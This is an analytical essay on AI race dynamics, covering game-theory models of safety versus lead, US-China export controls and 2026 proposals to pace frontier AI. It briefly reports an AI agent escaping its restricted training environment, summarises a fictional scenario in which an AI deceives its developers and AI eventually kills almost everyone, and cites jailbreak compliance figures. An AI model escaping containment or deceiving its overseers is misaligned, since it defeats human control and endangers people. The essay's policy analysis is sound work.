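*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much safety a leader would choose. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

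A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To win, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

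s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front:

s = Δ / e

or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the second team stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth more to it than the 0.24 from letting the leader win, so it would overtake the leader.

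| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Lead of 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Lead of 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

These results support the simple argument that a longer lead allows more safety, but halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead.

More competitors raise the risk of disaster when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are usually closer together in a larger field. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the average chance of disaster is 42% for two teams and 67% for five.

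Knowing more about capabilities also adds to the danger. In the same two-team case, the chance of disaster falls to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither team knows even that. A team that cannot tell whether a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners.

In the model, each team makes only one decision, capabilities never change, and the second team never wins when capabilities are public. The model therefore cannot show what happens when a follower takes risks of its own.

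### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), model a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait until it understands a technology better or use it straight away, choosing either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. The follower may catch up while both wait, and either side can cause a disaster that harms both.

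A clear lead is safer than a tie if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, because the follower then holds back. But a capable follower that badly wants to avoid losing will cut corners on safety, because it would lose if it waited. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the leader is about to win unless the follower acts now. Winning is worth 0 to the follower, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. The follower can deploy a risky system that wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. If neither happens, it loses anyway. The gamble is worth taking if

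e > d / (d + w)

If d is 10% and w is 30%, an enmity above 0.25 is enough to make a gamble attractive to the follower. If w is only 2%, the enmity has to exceed 0.83. Extending a lead therefore makes a gamble less attractive once the follower has little hope of winning, but turning a near-tie into a modest lead could provoke a gamble.

China's position has some features of the dangerous case. Its models are only months behind, but its chip production is years behind, so it is capable now and has reason to fear falling further back. Whether it would take a desperate risk depends on how permanent its leaders think defeat would be. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that favours a longer American lead, describes the competition as a contest with no end point. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to take that risk.

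Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase total risk, because a state that would have avoided a powerful system may use it once it is somewhat safer. Large enough improvements in safety outweigh this effect.

Falling behind may lead to unsafe development in practice as well as in theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect in a race game with human volunteers, though their behaviour is weak evidence about how governments would act.

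Safety also depends on what each side believes about the other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get there first, but the German project turned out to be far behind.

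In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, making both sides' capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each side to know only its own, except in a race where a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous in most cases, so the models do not settle whether the two countries should reveal how far apart they are. The effect would also depend on what they revealed, because China would appear far behind in chip production but close in model test results.

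### American companies also race each other

In the formula s = Δ / e, Δ is the lead over the nearest competitor. A leading American company's nearest competitor is often another American company. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its closest domestic rival and eight months ahead of China. It has two months of slack if it slows down alone, and eight if all the American companies slow down together. Export controls could extend the lead over China to 12 months, but they wouldn't change the lead over the domestic rival.

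*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its restricted training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". By its own account, the pause lasted less than two weeks, while Chinese developers were months behind, so it presumably weakened OpenAI's position against American rivals.

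Commercial pressure makes it harder to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and doubts that they should regulate themselves. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' existing ranking.

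In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, for example because job applicants prefer careful employers, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The company that does most to raise safety standards may therefore also reduce the time available to meet them.

American companies could try to slow down together. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, but some of this would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *America First* speculates that an agreement among American companies alone could slow the frontier and still preserve the national lead, especially if they released new abilities more slowly than they developed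 them. But if companies kept advancing in private, delaying releases would deprive foreign rivals of models to copy without giving safety researchers much more time.

### Spending the lead on capability

Even a government that could make its companies slow down might prefer to use the lead for something other than safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Anthropic describes this lead as breathing room for democracies to set rules, but in the scenario the United States also uses it for economic growth, exports and cyber defence. The paper recommends tightening controls on compute, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI. None of these three policies would require a company to spend any of the extra time on safety.

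In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an American company called OpenBrain discovers that its best AI system is probably deceiving it. The leading Chinese developer is about two months behind, helped by an earlier OpenBrain model that China stole. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

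In one ending of the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain applies quick fixes and races on, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it restricts the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives OpenBrain the compute of rival American companies, which lets it keep its lead while it does this work.

A two-month lead allows a total delay of only two months, so the slower path depends on the extra compute. If that compute doubled OpenBrain's supply, the company could use half of the total for safety and still have as much as before for capability. Adding it would also end the race at home, but would put enormous power in a few hands. The scenario is invented, so it cannot show how either choice would turn out, but it illustrates how little room for delay a national lead provides if the follower can steal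 the leader's work.

### What the follower might do

A follower has choices besides racing or giving up. If it expects to close the hardware gap eventually, it may wait and copy the leader's methods in the meantime. It may bargain, as China did when it asked the United States to relax controls on memory. It may also steal a model or an algorithm.

A rival could also sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would try to stop it. They could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, if that failed, attack its data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state avoids an all-out bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the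 attempt.

If this kind of deterrence works, a leader gains less by rushing and so has more reason to be careful. Deterrence also limits how useful a long lead can be, because a follower that expects the gap to grow has a reason to strike early, before the leader's AI can protect the leader.

Deterrence depends on whether the follower can see how close the leader is to dominance and stop it in time. Satellites can spot large data centres but not a better algorithm, and a leader could spread its work over many sites. The leader might also mistake an ordinary cyberattack for the start of something worse.

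In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic's 2028 scenario treats such an advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, trying to gain it could provoke aggression.

### The case for lengthening the lead

Anthropic argues that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without careful testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants the United States to prevent this by stopping chip smuggling, restricting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. It also thinks China would be more willing to engage on safety if the United States were far ahead.

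Anthropic adds that Chinese developers currently take fewer precautions, and reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to care which country leads, but they are weaker evidence about whether a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

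Compute controls alone would probably not produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute, up from about seven times now. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, an 11× gap is a lag of about 12.5 months, up from ten. A 24-month lag would require a 100× gap. Chinese models trail by less than these compute gaps imply, so most of the extra lead would have to come from stopping distillation, or from AI research that speeds up in proportion to compute.

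Another argument for export controls is that they give the United States leverage in negotiations. A country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept limits than one that expects to win, so giving up a compute advantage before negotiations would weaken the American position. But controls are useful as a bargaining chip only if the United States is prepared to trade them. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls in place, so American negotiators would have to offer China something else.

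### The case for an agreement while the lead lasts

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an agreement in which the follower does not pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the agreement because breaking it would leave that side worse off. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not build bombs with it.

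When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A follower close behind has a good chance of winning, so it needs a large reward for giving up. A leader far in front has little reason to share because the follower is not much of a threat. If this applies to AI, lengthening the lead could eventually make an agreement harder to reach, contrary to Anthropic's view that a large lead gives the best prospects.

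An agreement is also less risky for the leader while it is ahead. Suppose both countries agreed not to go beyond the level of today's best American models. China would need several months to reach that level, so it could not break the limit straight away, and inspectors could use that time to work out how to check compliance. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to trust China from the first day. The United States would still be giving up its lead, because China could keep advancing until it reached the limit too.

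Governments have made only a small start. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to use an AI dialogue with China in September 2026 to discuss the risk of losing control of AI and ways to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect the meeting to produce a treaty. That month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline could reduce the risk of misunderstandings, but it does not slow AI development.

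The United States could pursue both policies by keeping its controls during negotiations and offering to relax some of them in exchange for limits it could verify. This would fail if China believed the controls were permanent or expected to make enough chips of its own soon.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI presents shared rules as a way to keep cautious companies from falling behind. In the race model, such rules would let all the companies use their joint slack.

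OpenAI wants to measure progress with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. During its main training run, a model assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), and

perplexity = e^loss

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

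Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after the main training run. Kaplan added that a company could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

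These objections matter even more for a foreign rival. A Chinese developer could keep its model's loss above a limit and still improve the model through distillation. Outsiders can test a model themselves if its developer publishes the weights, but Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models private.

Competitors can also learn how close they are from published loss figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged this but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing the figures is a real risk if they reveal a close race.

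Neither proposal would bind a Chinese company. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan's reply covers how to measure progress but gives no one the power to enforce a limit abroad. OpenAI had called for international standards in September's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, but wanted the United States to lead. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules among democracies alone would leave a gap, and calls for the United Nations to set up a process for verifying limits on the most advanced AI.

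American companies could agree on a limit without waiting for China, but only while their joint lead lasts. If they stopped at today's level and China was eight months behind, they would have about eight months to get China's agreement, raise the limit or accept losing first place.
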